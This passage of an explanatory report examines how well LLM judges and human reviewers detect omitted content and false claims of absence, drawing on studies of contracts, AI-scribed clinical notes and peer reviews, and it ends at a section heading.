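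To check whether a clause reported missing is really absent, the lawyer can search for words such a clause usually contains, but the search will miss a clause with unusual wording. The lawyer can check all 29 or so absence claims about an average contract by reading the whole contract once, but then the model has saved little work. A tool could help by quoting the closest passages it rejected. This would expose clauses the model found but misclassified, though not those it never found.

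A model can also report a clause but omit one of its conditions. For example, it may report a non-compete clause without saying that the clause applies only within 50 miles. In this case the lawyer at least knows which clause to compare with the original.

If a model overlooks a missing term, its answer gives the lawyer nothing to check. A checklist turns some of these omissions into presence checks (closed questions about whether one named item is in the document), but only for listed terms. None of CUAD's 41 questions covers a waiver of consequential damages. A model could answer all of them correctly for the contract in *Perini*, and the lawyer still wouldn't learn that the waiver was missing.

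## Clinical notes: AI judges that look for omitted facts

Many doctors now use AI scribes, which record a consultation and draft the note for the patient's file. If the note omits an antibiotic allergy that the patient mentioned, the next doctor to read it may prescribe that antibiotic. Lawyers write their checklist before they read a contract, so it can lack a term that the contract needed. A checker of clinical notes can write a new list for each note, based on what the doctor and patient discussed in the transcript.

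### Omissions in scribes' notes

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, which Fox, Markham and colleagues released in August 2026, cites three audits in which omissions made up 54% to 86.3% of all errors in AI-written notes. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* compared six scribes for primary care and found deleted words or omissions at least once in each.

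Omissions are not always the most common error. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* tested a scribe that uses both video and sound to take medication histories. Of the scribe's 46 errors in 2,160 data points, 36 were wrong entries and 10 were missing ones. These histories record set items such as a drug's name, strength and dose, which may help prevent omissions in the same way as a lawyer's checklist.

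Doctors are supposed to correct the drafts, but some correct much more than others. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of UK general practitioners, 41% of those using a scribe said they corrected nearly all of its notes, and 16% said they corrected a tenth or less. Systematic human review covers few notes. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026), 31 physicians used a scribe for 7,545 notes over two months and rated 356 of them (4.7%) for omissions and other errors.

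Developers therefore use an LLM judge, a language model that checks another model's text. The judge reads the transcript and the note and reports any problems. Fox and colleagues tested whether such judges detect when a note omits something from the transcript.

### Removing one fact from a note

To run this test, the researchers needed notes known to be missing a particular fact. Two public collections, PriMock57 and ACI-Bench, pair acted or simulated consultations with notes by clinicians. A model compared 98 of these notes with their transcripts and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. It listed an average of 10.7 per note in PriMock57 and 7.1 in ACI-Bench, and more than half of them were missing facts. A doctor would probably have found fewer, because the model applied a strict standard and PriMock57's notes are brief by design, but the notes were still too incomplete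 to use as an answer key.

Fox and colleagues built the answer key from the transcripts instead:

1. A model that sees only the transcript lists the facts that a complete note should contain, each with a short quotation as evidence. The result is a fact sheet.
2. Three further model calls check that the transcript supports each fact, that the facts matter clinically, and that nothing came from outside the transcript.
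3. A model corrects the clinician's note against the fact sheet. The corrected version is the clean note.
4. The researchers make a flawed twin of the clean note by removing one fact. For comparison, they make other twins by adding or altering one.

The team wrote some of the consultations itself and listed their facts by hand. For 27 of these, the model's fact sheets included 646 of the 650 hand-listed facts. The model's sheets were longer, averaging 42 facts compared with 24 in the handmade lists, so the team kept only core facts, those whose absence would make a competent clinician consider the note deficient.

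Facts were hard to remove completely because clinical notes often repeat them. Of the 1,791 facts the researchers located in clean notes, 32% appeared in more than one place. Two models from different developers checked 126 attempts to remove every mention of a fact, and 55 (44%) failed. In 29 of the failures, some trace of the fact remained, and in 28 the note no longer read naturally. Some attempts failed because the target bundled several facts, so the failure rate for single facts may be lower.

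Many real omissions are therefore partial, and the benchmark includes three levels of omission. Suppose a doctor finds a positive Murphy's sign (pain under the ribs that suggests an inflamed gallbladder), and the note records it under both "Examination" and "Assessment".

| Level | What is left in the note | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Complete removal | Nothing about the sign | 150 |
| Fragment trace | Part of the deleted statement, or a phrase next to it | 86 |
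| Restatement trace | A second full statement, such as the one under "Assessment" | 57 |

Besides these 293 omissions, the dataset has 202 pairs in which the flawed version contains an added or altered statement. Each omission is also graded by severity. It is critical if it could change care or create a safety risk, as a missing drug allergy could, supporting if it weakens the record but is unlikely to change what happens next, and peripheral if it has no plausible clinical consequence. Without written criteria, two models barely agreed on these grades (a Cohen's kappa of 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). With a written rubric, two models reached 0.66, but they were a different pair and graded more items.

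### Scoring a judge with and without the intact note

Fox and colleagues scored the judges in two ways. Paired discrimination measures how often a judge gives the flawed note a lower score than its clean twin. A tie counts as half:

paired discrimination = (pairs ranked correctly + ½ × ties) / all pairs

A judge that ignores the difference between the notes scores 0.5. One design ranked 27% of the omission pairs correctly and gave both notes the same score in 63%. Ties count as half, so the design scored 0.27 + 0.315 = 0.585.

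A hospital can't use this measure because it has only the scribe's note, and it wouldn't need the judge if it had the intact twin. The judge sees one note and either flags it or doesn't. The detection rate is the share of notes with an omission that the judge flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of complete notes that it flags. An unflagged omission is a missed omission, and a flag on a complete note amounts to a false absence if the judge complains that something is missing. The researchers call detection usable if its rate exceeds the false-alarm rate by more than chance and the false-alarm rate is at most 10%.

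### What eight judge designs detected

The main experiment used one GPT-family model as the judge in eight designs, one for each combination of three either-or choices. The researchers prompted the judge either to check only whether the transcript supported the note, or to check also whether the note left out anything important. The judge either answered yes or no or gave a score from 0 to 10. The researchers either asked it once or asked it eight times and combined the answers.

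Across the eight designs, paired discrimination was 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered content and 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions. Four of the designs included no question about missing information, so the low end of the omission range is unsurprising. The table shows the other four.

| Answer | Paired, added or altered | Paired, omissions | Notes with an omission flagged | Clean notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
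| Yes/no, asked once | 0.792 | 0.539 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Yes/no, asked eight times | 0.869 | 0.591 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Score, asked once | 0.895 | 0.585 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| Score, asked eight times | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

None of the eight AI judges was usable on single notes. The judge that was best at ranking pairs of notes flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of those without one, a difference that could be due to chance.

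More than nine in ten of the added or altered statements were critical, compared with about half of the omissions, and more serious errors should be easier to notice. This difference explains only a small part of the gap, since the best design still scored 0.683 on critical omissions. The added and altered pairs also came from an earlier version of the benchmark. When the researchers counted only the newly built omissions, the best design's score fell to 0.610 and the gap widened.

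The asymmetry also appeared with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored at least 0.95 on added or altered content and 0.55 to 0.68 on omissions in two of the designs. But Gemini did better than the first model on single notes. When prompted once for a score on accuracy and completeness, it flagged 19.9% of notes with an omission and 2.1% of clean ones. The failure on single notes is therefore partly due to the first model and its settings. The first model ran without reasoning, to reflect the cost and speed limits the researchers expect in practice. Gemini's reasoning could be reduced but not switched off.

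### Remedies that mostly moved the threshold

Fox and colleagues tried five kinds of change. The first three, which define the eight designs, were asking about completeness, using a score and asking eight times. Each added about 0.04 to 0.05 to paired discrimination on average. On single notes, these three changes mainly affected how readily the judge flagged anything. Adding completeness to the single yes/no question raised detection from 9.6% to 40.3% and false alarms from 8.9% to 31.8%.

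The fourth change was to the prompt of a judge that the researchers' company already used. The prompt included the instruction "Omissions are NOT errors", and deleting it didn't help. Adding an explicit instruction to report clinically significant omissions roughly doubled the detection rate, from 13.1% to 25.6%. The false-alarm rate stayed at 12.1%, still above the 10% limit.

For the fifth, they used GEPA, a method in which one model reads a judge's mistakes and rewrites its prompt, and a program keeps the rewrites that score better. One rewrite gained 5.2 points of paired discrimination on the 20 consultations used to choose between candidates, but that gain was within the range of chance. On 47 consultations that the search had never used, the rewrite scored 2.3 points lower than the original prompt.

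The judges in all of these tests answered without reasoning first. When the researchers let the plain scoring judge reason at length, its paired discrimination on the 47 held-out consultations rose from 0.570 to 0.670, so the negative results apply to judges that answer immediately. Reasoning did not remove the asymmetry, since scores on added or altered content rose too.

The researchers attribute the difficulty to the open-ended question "Is anything missing?", which gives the judge nothing to look up. They cite AbsenceBench's attention explanation, but their results don't depend on it. A person asked the same question would also have to work out what the note should contain before looking for gaps.

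### Listing the facts and checking each one

Replacing the open question with presence checks, one closed question for each fact in the transcript, helped most. *Extrinsically-Focused Evaluation of Omissions in Medical Summarization* (Schumacher, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2023) had already used this idea in its MED-OMIT metric, which breaks the source into separate facts, checks whether a summary includes each one, and weights the omitted facts by clinical importance. Fox and colleagues applied the idea to judges that must decide whether to flag a note.

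Their pipeline has four steps:

1. One model lists the important facts in the transcript without seeing the note. The average list had 39 facts.
2. A second model removes unsupported or repeated facts and grades the severity of the rest, leaving about 38.
3. The judge receives the note and the list, without the severity grades, and marks each fact as fully present, partly present or absent.
4. A model looks again for the facts marked absent. It can overturn a verdict only by quoting the passage that contains the fact.

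The quotation in the fourth step is evidence against the judge's claim that a fact is absent, and a program confirms that the quoted words are in the note. In one test, this step re-examined 299 facts that the judge had marked absent and found 79 of them, about 26%, in the notes. The corrections hardly changed the pipeline's overall results, but they suggest that at least a quarter of the judge's initial absence claims were false.

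The pipeline must then combine about 38 verdicts into one decision. Averaging them works poorly because one missing fact changes the average by less than three percentage points. Average coverage was 95.3% for clean notes and 92.9% for notes with an omission. Flagging a note whenever the judge marks any fact as absent produces too many false alarms. If the judge wrongly marks 1% of the present facts as absent, and its errors are independent, it will make at least one such error in 1 − 0.99³⁸ = 32% of complete notes. In a cheaper version of the pipeline without severity grades, this rule would have flagged 72.3% of the clean notes.

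Fox and colleagues chose to flag a note only if a critical fact is missing. On the held-out consultations, this rule detected 20.6% of the notes with an omission, with a false-alarm rate of 2.1%. Averaging the same verdicts detected 7.6% at the same false-alarm rate. Extending the rule to supporting facts raised detection to 59.0% on the full benchmark, but also flagged 35.7% of the clean notes, because good notes often leave such facts out.

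Another experiment separated the effect of the list from that of the closed questions. When the plain judge was given the pipeline's list but still asked for one overall score, its paired discrimination rose from 0.570 to 0.634. The cheaper version of the pipeline, which asks for a verdict on every fact, reached 0.786, so the list accounted for about a third of the gain. With both the list and extra reasoning, the single-score judge reached only 0.699.

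### The pipeline and the single prompt

The second method that helped used a prompt that GEPA had produced in an early search. The prompt told the judge to "build a mental inventory" of the important facts in the transcript and then check the note for them. Without reasoning, the judge had no room to do this, and it flagged 23.0% of notes with an omission and 21.9% of clean ones. With reasoning, it gave most clean notes a perfect 10, so the researchers could flag any note that scored lower.

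| | Pipeline | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with an omission flagged | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Notes with a critical omission flagged | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| Clean notes flagged | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Cost per note | $0.45 | $0.046 |
| What the reader gets | The missing fact, its severity and a quotation | A score below 10 |

If 100 notes in a batch of 1,000 lacked an important fact, the pipeline would find about 25 of them and raise 24 false alarms, while the single prompt would find about 37 and raise 56 false alarms. Both would miss most of the faulty notes, but about half of the pipeline's flags would be correct, compared with 40% of the prompt's.

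A flag from the pipeline is also quicker to check. If the flag is for a missing clindamycin allergy, for example, the doctor can confirm the omission in seconds. With only a score of 9, the doctor has to compare the whole note with the transcript. The scoring prompt also includes an instruction to list what is missing, but the comparison with the pipeline uses only the score.

The pipeline's cost falls to $0.14 a note when several notes share one transcript. The prompt's price is for one call, but its detection rate comes from a majority vote over three runs. Single runs had slightly higher detection rates, from 38.6% to 41.0%, with false alarm rates from 6.2% to 9.8%.

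The pipeline can also miss invented statements, because it checks whether the transcript's facts are in the note. Its paired discrimination on added or altered content was 0.661, compared with 0.978 for the single prompt. A clinic using the pipeline would need a second judge to look for invented content.

Gemini's results make the case for restructuring the task less clear. On the held-out consultations, the pipeline with Gemini as the checker detected 22.1% of notes with an omission, a modest gain over the 16.5% Gemini detected when answering the plain scoring question. Both had a false-alarm rate of 2.1%, but the pipeline is much more expensive. When Fox and colleagues flagged every note that Gemini scored below 10, the plain question detected 44.9% of the omissions in the full benchmark, with a false-alarm rate of 9.6%. They discount this result because it depends on Gemini giving clean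 notes exactly 10, but their own single prompt depends on the same behavior. They also didn't test whether the plain question would work this way with the first model if it could reason.

The researchers built the benchmark by first listing facts from the transcript, and the pipeline starts the same way. This could favour it over judges that apply a different standard for what a note should contain. A simpler fact-listing method, with its own prompts and a different model writing the list, ranked the held-out pairs about as well, so the pipeline's success doesn't depend on shared prompts or models. However, no clinician outside the team has confirmed that a note is inadequate without the removed facts. Fox and colleagues call this the main unresolved question about the benchmark.

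The researchers also have a commercial interest. They work at Composo, which sells tools for evaluating AI systems, and they designed the pipeline they recommend. One of them, a physician, reviewed ten notes on which the pipeline and the best of the eight designs disagreed. The physician did not know which had given which verdict, and sided with the pipeline every time. An outside clinician checked the severity rubric but not the judges' verdicts. The team has released the benchmark, the prompts and the judges' answers, so others can rerun the comparison.

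### Facts restated elsewhere in the note

Both methods failed on restatement traces. The table shows detection by how much of the fact remained. The pipeline's figures come from the held-out consultations and the prompt's from the full benchmark, so the table is more useful for seeing the pattern within each method than for comparing the two.

| | Complete removal | Fragment trace | Restatement trace |
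|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | 33.9% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Single prompt | 53.3% | 27.9% | 7.0% |

On the full benchmark, the pipeline flagged none of the 57 notes with a restatement trace, and the single prompt flagged four, about as many as its false-alarm rate would produce. This is because the correct answer to "Is this fact in the note?" is yes if the note's assessment still mentions the Murphy's sign. The cheaper pipeline's instructions to the checker count a fact as captured even in "an unexpected section of the note", and the single prompt tells the judge not to penalise a note for recording a fact only once.

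By the definitions used here, a note with a restatement trace contains the fact, so a judge that said the fact was missing from the note would be reporting a false absence. Fox and colleagues argue that the note is still defective. In 55 of the 61 restatement pairs they built, the surviving mention was under a different heading from the deleted one, so a doctor who reads only the examination section would miss it. But 37 of the surviving mentions were in the assessment or plan, which many readers would look at. The researchers suggest checking each section separately. The judge would then check whether the right section contains the fact, rather than whether the note does, and this would require rules about where each fact belongs.

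Excluding these pairs raises the pipeline's detection rate from 24.6% to about 31% and the prompt's from 36.9% to 44%. The higher figures are more appropriate for readers who consider a restated fact adequately recorded.

Models that look for omissions in real notes can also report a fact as missing when the note states it elsewhere. Fox and colleagues ran three commercial scribes on 142 consultations and had models search the resulting notes for errors. A panel of models then checked each suspected error and upheld 6.1% of the suspected omissions, compared with 32.2% of the suspected wrong doses. In a sample of 40 rejected omissions, a quarter were rejected because the note stated the fact elsewhere, although a smaller pilot sample contained no such cases.

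### Results on real scribes' notes

The researchers also ran three of their judges on 261 of these commercial notes. The panel had confirmed an omission in 87 and found no errors in the other 174.

| Judge, at its original threshold | Notes with a confirmed omission flagged | Notes with no confirmed error flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Best of the eight designs | 29.9% | 9.8% |
| Pipeline | 51.7% | 22.4% |
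| Single prompt | 85.1% | 44.2% |

Both rates rose for every judge, mainly because real notes leave out more than the one fact the researchers removed from each benchmark note. The pipeline marked 2.0 facts absent per real note, compared with 1.1 in the benchmark. Some of the flags in the last column may be correct, since the panel's search was not exhaustive. When the researchers lowered the single prompt's threshold to flag only scores below 8, the prompt detected 32.2% with a false-alarm rate of 5.2%. That is better than the best of the eight designs, but by less than in the benchmark.

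The pipeline flagged 45 of the notes with a confirmed omission. In 34 of those 45, a flag named the fact that the panel had found missing, according to an automatic comparison of the wording. The comparison is approximate, but it gives some evidence that the flags would direct a doctor to the missing fact.

### Other studies of judges and human reviewers

In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) independently found similar results on a different task. They asked three models to judge whether a chatbot's answer to a patient left out important information. They compared the judges with clinicians' assessments using the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen complete answer above a randomly chosen incomplete one. Chance is 0.5, and the judges scored between 0.49 and 0.66. Even with the judges' ratings, clinicians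 would have had to read at least 90% of the answers to catch 90% of the incomplete ones.

Worked examples and more detailed rubrics often made the judges flag more answers without consistently improving the AUC, which matches what Fox and colleagues found when they changed their prompts. DeLucia and colleagues did not test added or altered content. Their results therefore support the finding that judges are poor at noticing omissions, but do not show whether judges are worse at noticing omissions than other errors.

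They also examined whether judges and clinicians identified the same omissions. When both called an answer incomplete, a model that compared their explanations found the same main concern in 24.6% of cases and entirely different concerns in 30.2%. For a question about lifting weights during pregnancy, the clinician said the answer lacked a warning about weights that could fall on the abdomen, while the judge said it lacked advice on when to stop exercising and seek care. A program that revised the answer using the judge's comments would leave the clinician's concern unaddressed.

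Checklists did not help when a model had to write them. DeLucia and colleagues had a model list the points each answer should cover and then check them one by one. On one set of 540 answers, all three judges had an AUC of 0.50 or 0.51, which is about chance. A transcript contains most of what belongs in the note, but a patient's question doesn't contain the facts a good answer needs.

Fox and colleagues cite one study with the opposite result, *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions* (Hussain, Malin and colleagues, 2026). It tested judges on chatbots' replies to people with mental health concerns, and the judges had higher F1 scores for omissions than for hallucinations. On one public dataset, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.59 for omissions and 0.03 for hallucinations. Fox and colleagues attribute this to differences in the task and to F1's dependence on how common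 each error is. The second explanation has some support, because 51% of those replies had an omission and 24% had a hallucination. A judge that reported an omission in every reply would have scored 0.68 for omissions.

The metric doesn't fully explain the result, though. The published figures imply that GPT-4o-mini flagged about 49% of the replies with an omission and 18% of those without, much better than chance. It caught only 1.6% of the hallucinations. The task may explain this difference. In one example from Hussain and colleagues, a user mentions thoughts of self-harm and the reply gives no crisis line. A model can detect that omission without consulting any document, but it has no transcript against which to check an invented claim. Newer models were less selective on the researchers' own dataset. GPT-5 flagged 72% of the replies with an omission but, by the same calculation, about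 half of those without. For o3, the figures were 86% and about three quarters.

People miss omissions too, but perhaps no more often than other errors. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught between a quarter and a third of the planted errors, with similar rates for omissions and factual mistakes. In another study they cite, clinicians who had the source document beside them found 50.4% of omissions. These figures come from different tasks, and the researchers did not test people on their own notes, so it is unclear whether doctors would do better than the pipeline or the single prompt. They found no published figures on how often people notice that a fact is missing from one section when another section still states it.

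## Peer review: claims that a paper lacks something

Before accepting a scientific paper, a conference or journal asks a few researchers to read and criticise it. Many of their criticisms are absence claims. A reviewer may write that the paper lacks a baseline (a comparison with an existing method), an ablation (an experiment that removes one component to see how much it contributes), a citation, or a discussion of limitations. A judge of clinical notes can compare a note with a transcript, but reviewers have no fuller text to compare a paper with, so they decide for themselves what it should contain and report what they didn't find.

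Requests and questions can also imply that a paper lacks something. "Please also evaluate with AutoAttack" implies the authors haven't run this test, and "How did you choose these learning rates?" implies the paper doesn't explain the choice. If the implied claim is false, the authors have to point the reviewer to the right page, and an editor who doesn't check may reject the paper for lacking an experiment it reports. Human reviewers make this mistake too, so their error rate is a natural baseline for judging AI reviewers.

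### Turning each criticism into a statement to look up

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review*, studied reviews from a 2021 experiment at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. Two committees reviewed the same papers without communicating. The public records cover 298 accepted papers, with 2,319 reviews and 596 decision notes by area chairs, the senior researchers who oversee a paper's reviews. A language model, Grok 4.5, processed them in four steps:

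1. It splits each review into claims that make one point each, copied word for word.
2. It rewrites each claim as a positive statement about the paper. For example, a request for an ablation of one part of the training method becomes a statement that the paper contains this ablation. A pure judgement, such as a complaint about vague writing, can't be rewritten in this way.
3. It labels what would settle the claim (the paper, other literature, the world or nothing) and whether the claim assumes that the paper lacks something.
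4. For 101 of the papers, it reads each criticism, the rewritten statement and the full paper, and gives a verdict.

The second step turns an open complaint into a presence check, as the fact list did for clinical notes. The verdicts follow strict rules:

- *Refuted* requires a quotation of at least eight consecutive words from the paper that contradicts the reviewer. A program confirms that the words are in the paper and downgrades the verdict if they aren't.
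- *Upheld* applies only when the reviewer said that something was missing. The checker must have searched for it under at least three terms, such as synonyms or abbreviations, without finding it.
- *Partial* means that the paper has related material that doesn't fully answer the criticism. A paper that explains something badly still explains it, so this verdict applies there too.
- The remaining verdicts cover claims that the text can't settle and cases where the checker can't tell.

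To refute a criticism that a paper lacks something, the checker points to a passage that anyone can read, much like the verified quotations in some debate experiments. It has no such passage to show when it upholds a criticism, so readers have to rely on its own claim that the content is missing. The checker had the whole paper, but it could still overlook a passage that uses none of its search terms.

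Under the quotation rule, the program checks that the quoted words exist, but not that they answer the criticism. A baseline that appears only as a row in a table may not have eight consecutive words to quote, so the rule probably leaves some false absences uncounted.

To test the checker, Liu and colleagues took 25 sentences from papers and turned each into a criticism that the paper lacks that content. The checker should refute each criticism when given the source paper and uphold it when given an unrelated one. It gave the right verdict in 48 of 50 cases. These cases are easier than most real ones, because the paper either contained the content in full or was on another subject. A real reviewer may ask for an experiment that the paper describes in different words or only partly provides.

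### How many criticisms turned out to be false

The table shows the verdicts by kind of claim. The percentages don't add up to 100 because the checker often gave neither of these verdicts.

| Kind of claim | Claims judged | Upheld | Refuted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete: a fact or request that the paper can settle | 5,527 | 34.1% | 18.2% |
| Conceptual: a judgement, such as "the techniques look incremental" | 1,776 | 13.9% | 6.8% |
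| Out of scope: only other work or the world can settle it | 444 | 24.3% | 8.8% |
| All | 7,747 | 28.9% | 15.0% |

In 89.1% of the 1,164 refuted claims, the reviewer assumed that the paper lacked something. One reviewer was surprised to see "no mention" of a paper by de Haan and colleagues on imitation learning, but the reviewed paper has a sentence describing that work.

These figures don't establish that absence claims are wrong more often than other criticisms, because Liu and colleagues don't report what share of all the claims assumed an absence. At least 42% of the judged claims did. By definition, all of the roughly 2,240 upheld claims say that something is missing, and so do about 1,040 of the refuted ones. Some of the partial and undecided claims must be absence claims too.

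In the same data, about 32% of absence claims with a clear verdict were false. This isn't the false-absence rate f, which would also require counting everything in each paper that a reviewer might have reported missing but didn't. That number is surely large, so f is probably much lower than 32%.

The study's main weakness is that the checker read the final version of each paper, not the one the reviewers read. Authors could revise accepted papers before publication. If a reviewer correctly wrote that a submission had no ablation and the authors then added one, the checker would mark the criticism as refuted. Absence claims are the most vulnerable to this problem, and they account for nearly nine in ten refutations. Even the sentence about de Haan and colleagues may have been added after review.

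Other features of the method lower the rate, since only a verified quotation counts as a refutation. Liu and colleagues can't tell which effect is larger, so reviewers' true error rate could be higher or lower than 18.2%.

Running the quotation-based checker on papers that were never revised would avoid this problem. *CLAIMCHECK* (Ou, Walden and colleagues, 2025) uses reviews of rejected NeurIPS submissions only, because the public version of a rejected paper is the one the reviewers read. The checker's error rate on such papers might not match its rate on accepted papers, since rejected papers may well have more real gaps, which would make more of their reviewers' absence claims true.

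### What the area chairs kept

A false criticism does less harm if the area chair ignores it. On average, a committee's reviewers raised 18 distinct issues, and the area chair's note contained four claims. Area chairs kept in their notes 5.7% of the issues that one reviewer raised, 27.1% of those that two raised, and 56.5% of those that three or more raised.

Whether an issue was correct made no visible difference to whether area chairs kept it. Among issues raised by a single reviewer, they kept about 5% of each kind, whether upheld, partial or refuted. Among issues raised by several reviewers, they kept between 30% and 41% of each kind, with overlapping margins of error. Liu and colleagues conclude that the area chair "filters by consensus, not by truth".

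Claims that the other committee also raised were upheld and refuted at almost the same rates as claims it didn't raise (within 0.8 percentage points). Filtering by consensus would therefore do little to separate true criticisms from false ones, perhaps because two reviewers can overlook the same appendix.

The problem with final versions affects these findings too. Authors are probably most likely to add material when several reviewers or the area chair ask for it, and each such addition makes a correct criticism look wrong. This could hide a tendency for area chairs to keep correct criticisms, or for reviewers to agree on them.

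A little under half of the claims in area chairs' notes matched nothing in the reviews they had read. The checker refuted 23% of these claims, compared with 16% of the claims that came from a review, though the difference could be due to chance.

### How much one reviewer overlooks

The two committees also provide evidence about omissions that reviewers miss. Together, a paper's reviewers raised an average of 27 distinct issues, and a single reviewer raised about a fifth of them. Of these issues, 81% were each mentioned by only one reviewer.

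When nearly every issue comes from one person, further reviewers would probably find many more. To estimate how many, Liu and colleagues used Chao2, a formula that ecologists use to estimate how many species live in an area from a few surveys. Let S be the number of issues that m reviewers raised, f₁ the number that exactly one of them raised, and f₂ the number that exactly two raised. Then

estimated total = S + ((m − 1)/m) · f₁(f₁ − 1) / (2(f₂ + 1))

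Suppose eight reviewers raise 27 issues, 22 of them once and three of them twice. The second term is (7/8) · (22 · 21)/8, or about 51, so the estimated total is about 78. For the real papers, the median estimate was about 90 issues, and on average a single reviewer raised about 6% of the estimated total.

The estimate counts every issue that reviewers like these would raise, including false ones, and leaves out gaps that none of them would notice, so a reviewer doesn't necessarily miss 94% of a paper's real gaps. It still suggests that when a reviewer doesn't mention missing baselines or ablations, this is weak evidence that the paper has all the ones it needs.

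### HalluPeer: planting errors in human reviews

Conferences have begun to use AI reviewers. According to *HalluPeer* (Lin, Yao and colleagues, 2026), the AI conference AAAI piloted language models in 2026 for initial reviews and for summaries to its committees. *HalluPeer* introduces a benchmark that tests whether automatic checkers can find false statements in reviews. It draws on 12,000 papers and 38,063 human reviews from the machine learning conferences NeurIPS and ICLR. A language model rewrote sentences in the reviews to introduce a specified error, such as a wrong number or an exaggerated result. A check then discarded rewrites that kept the original meaning.

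The checkers had to say whether a sentence, or a whole review, contained a false statement. Lin and colleagues scored them with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect classification and 0 for chance. It uses all four outcomes, where TP and FP are correct and false alarms, TN is the number of clean items passed, and FN is the number of errors missed:

MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

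The table gives results for the reviews from NeurIPS 2024. The first four rows are fact-checking tools built for other kinds of text.

| Checker | MCC, single sentences | MCC, whole reviews |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | −0.01 | 0.03 |
| True-NLI | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| seNtLI-style pipeline | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 0.26 | 0.02 |
| GPT-5.2, plain prompt | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| Qwen3-32B, plain prompt | 0.54 | 0.25 |
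| Qwen3-32B, examples in the prompt | 0.61 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained on HalluPeer | 0.87 | 0.81 |

The off-the-shelf tools were close to chance on whole reviews. Among methods without training, Qwen3-32B scored best on single sentences when given worked examples of hallucinations and passages retrieved from the paper, but these additions didn't help with whole reviews. GPT-5.2 flagged 89% of the altered reviews, but its published accuracy and precision imply that it also flagged about 73% of the unaltered ones.

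Training a checker on HalluPeer helped far more than any prompt. The checker might have learned to recognise the style of the model that planted the errors, so Lin and colleagues also tested it on errors planted by two other models. Its scores changed little. But all three models planted errors by the same method, so the checker may still depend on features of that method.

### When the checker sees only part of the paper

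Some checkers received only passages retrieved from the paper by keyword search. With examples in the prompt, Qwen3-32B scored about the same with these passages as with the whole paper. But when a different prompt told it to list the strongest evidence for and against each sentence and then decide, its MCC on whole reviews fell from 0.26 with the whole paper to 0.15 with the retrieved passages.

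When given the whole paper, the model flagged 61% of the altered reviews and about 34% of the unaltered ones. When given retrieved passages instead, it flagged 77% and about 63%. Lin and colleagues suggest that the search left out evidence that this prompt depends on. The prompt defines a hallucination as a claim that the evidence contradicts or doesn't support, so a true statement counts as a hallucination whenever the search misses the passage that supports it.

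As in the staff turnover example, a missed passage would have the opposite effect on a reviewer's claim that a paper lacks something, making the claim look true. An aggregate score like HalluPeer's can't separate these two effects.

Training an AI reviewer on excerpts may also make it more likely to produce unsupported claims. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ACTREVIEW*, trained one version of a reviewer on retrieved passages and another on full papers, then tested both with full papers. On 50 cases that required reading across sections, 22% of outputs from the version trained on passages contained an unsupported claim, compared with 14% from the version trained on full papers. With so few cases, this is a difference of only four outputs.

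### Does HalluPeer include false absences?

The introduction to HalluPeer gives "falsely asserting a missing baseline" as its first example of a hallucination in a review. But the errors planted in the reviews come from a tree of error types with 265 nodes, and none of its nine main branches is about absence. The branches are wrong numbers, wrong entities, falsely combined facts, misattribution, overgeneralisation, faulty reasoning, exaggeration, wrong tense or time, and misread meaning. Lin and colleagues print only some of the lower nodes, so false claims of absence could appear further down one of these branches.

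One reviewer in the study complained that a figure "only demonstrates the addition of a single object". Lin and colleagues counted this as a hallucination because the figure also shows a changed background and a removed person. The word "only" makes the sentence an absence claim, but they classified it as misattribution because it mischaracterised a result. It was one of 11 errors they confirmed among 200 sentences that their trained checker flagged in human reviews. The other ten mostly misstate or exaggerate something in the paper, such as the name of a method or the value of a threshold.

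The unaltered reviews may also contain false claims that a paper lacks something. Lin and colleagues tried to exclude unreliable reviews by keeping only those whose main points matched the meta-review, the summary that an area chair writes. But in the NeurIPS 2021 data, area chairs kept false and true criticisms at about the same rate, so a match with the meta-review is little evidence that a criticism is true. If a false claim survives the filter, HalluPeer treats the sentence as clean, and a checker that correctly flags it loses marks.

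### Conflicting counts of errors in human reviews

In a second test, two experts compared 1,161 NeurIPS 2024 reviews with the papers and found only 20 hallucinations, or one in every 58 reviews. Duarte and colleagues counted 0.32 per human review, using a definition that can miss false claims that something is absent. Liu and colleagues checked 101 papers, which had roughly 790 reviews. After setting aside a share of the refuted claims to account for area chairs' notes, about 1.4 remain per review, around 80 times the rate the two experts found.

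Differences between the conferences can't plausibly explain a gap this large. Material added to the final versions raises the highest count, but the definitions probably matter more. Liu and colleagues' checker tested every claim, including questions and requests, and searched the paper for whatever the reviewer said was missing. The experts read each review for genuine hallucinations. A reader who knows the paper will notice a wrong model name, but may take "the paper doesn't compare with X" for ordinary criticism without checking whether X is there.

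The choice of count affects how to read HalluPeer's main results. If reviews contain more than one false statement on average, many of the "clean" reviews contain false statements, and some of GPT-5.2's supposed false alarms were correct.

Lin and colleagues also ran several checkers on the 1,161 real reviews. Their trained Qwen3-32B flagged all 20 reviews with a known hallucination, but also 252 others. Claude Opus 4.7, prompted but not specially trained, flagged 17 of the 20 and only three others. This is far better than the off-the-shelf tools did on planted errors, and shows that a strong general model can recognise the kind of error that the experts noticed. The test provides little evidence about false claims of absence that the experts may have missed.

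### Labels that combine "missing" and "weak"

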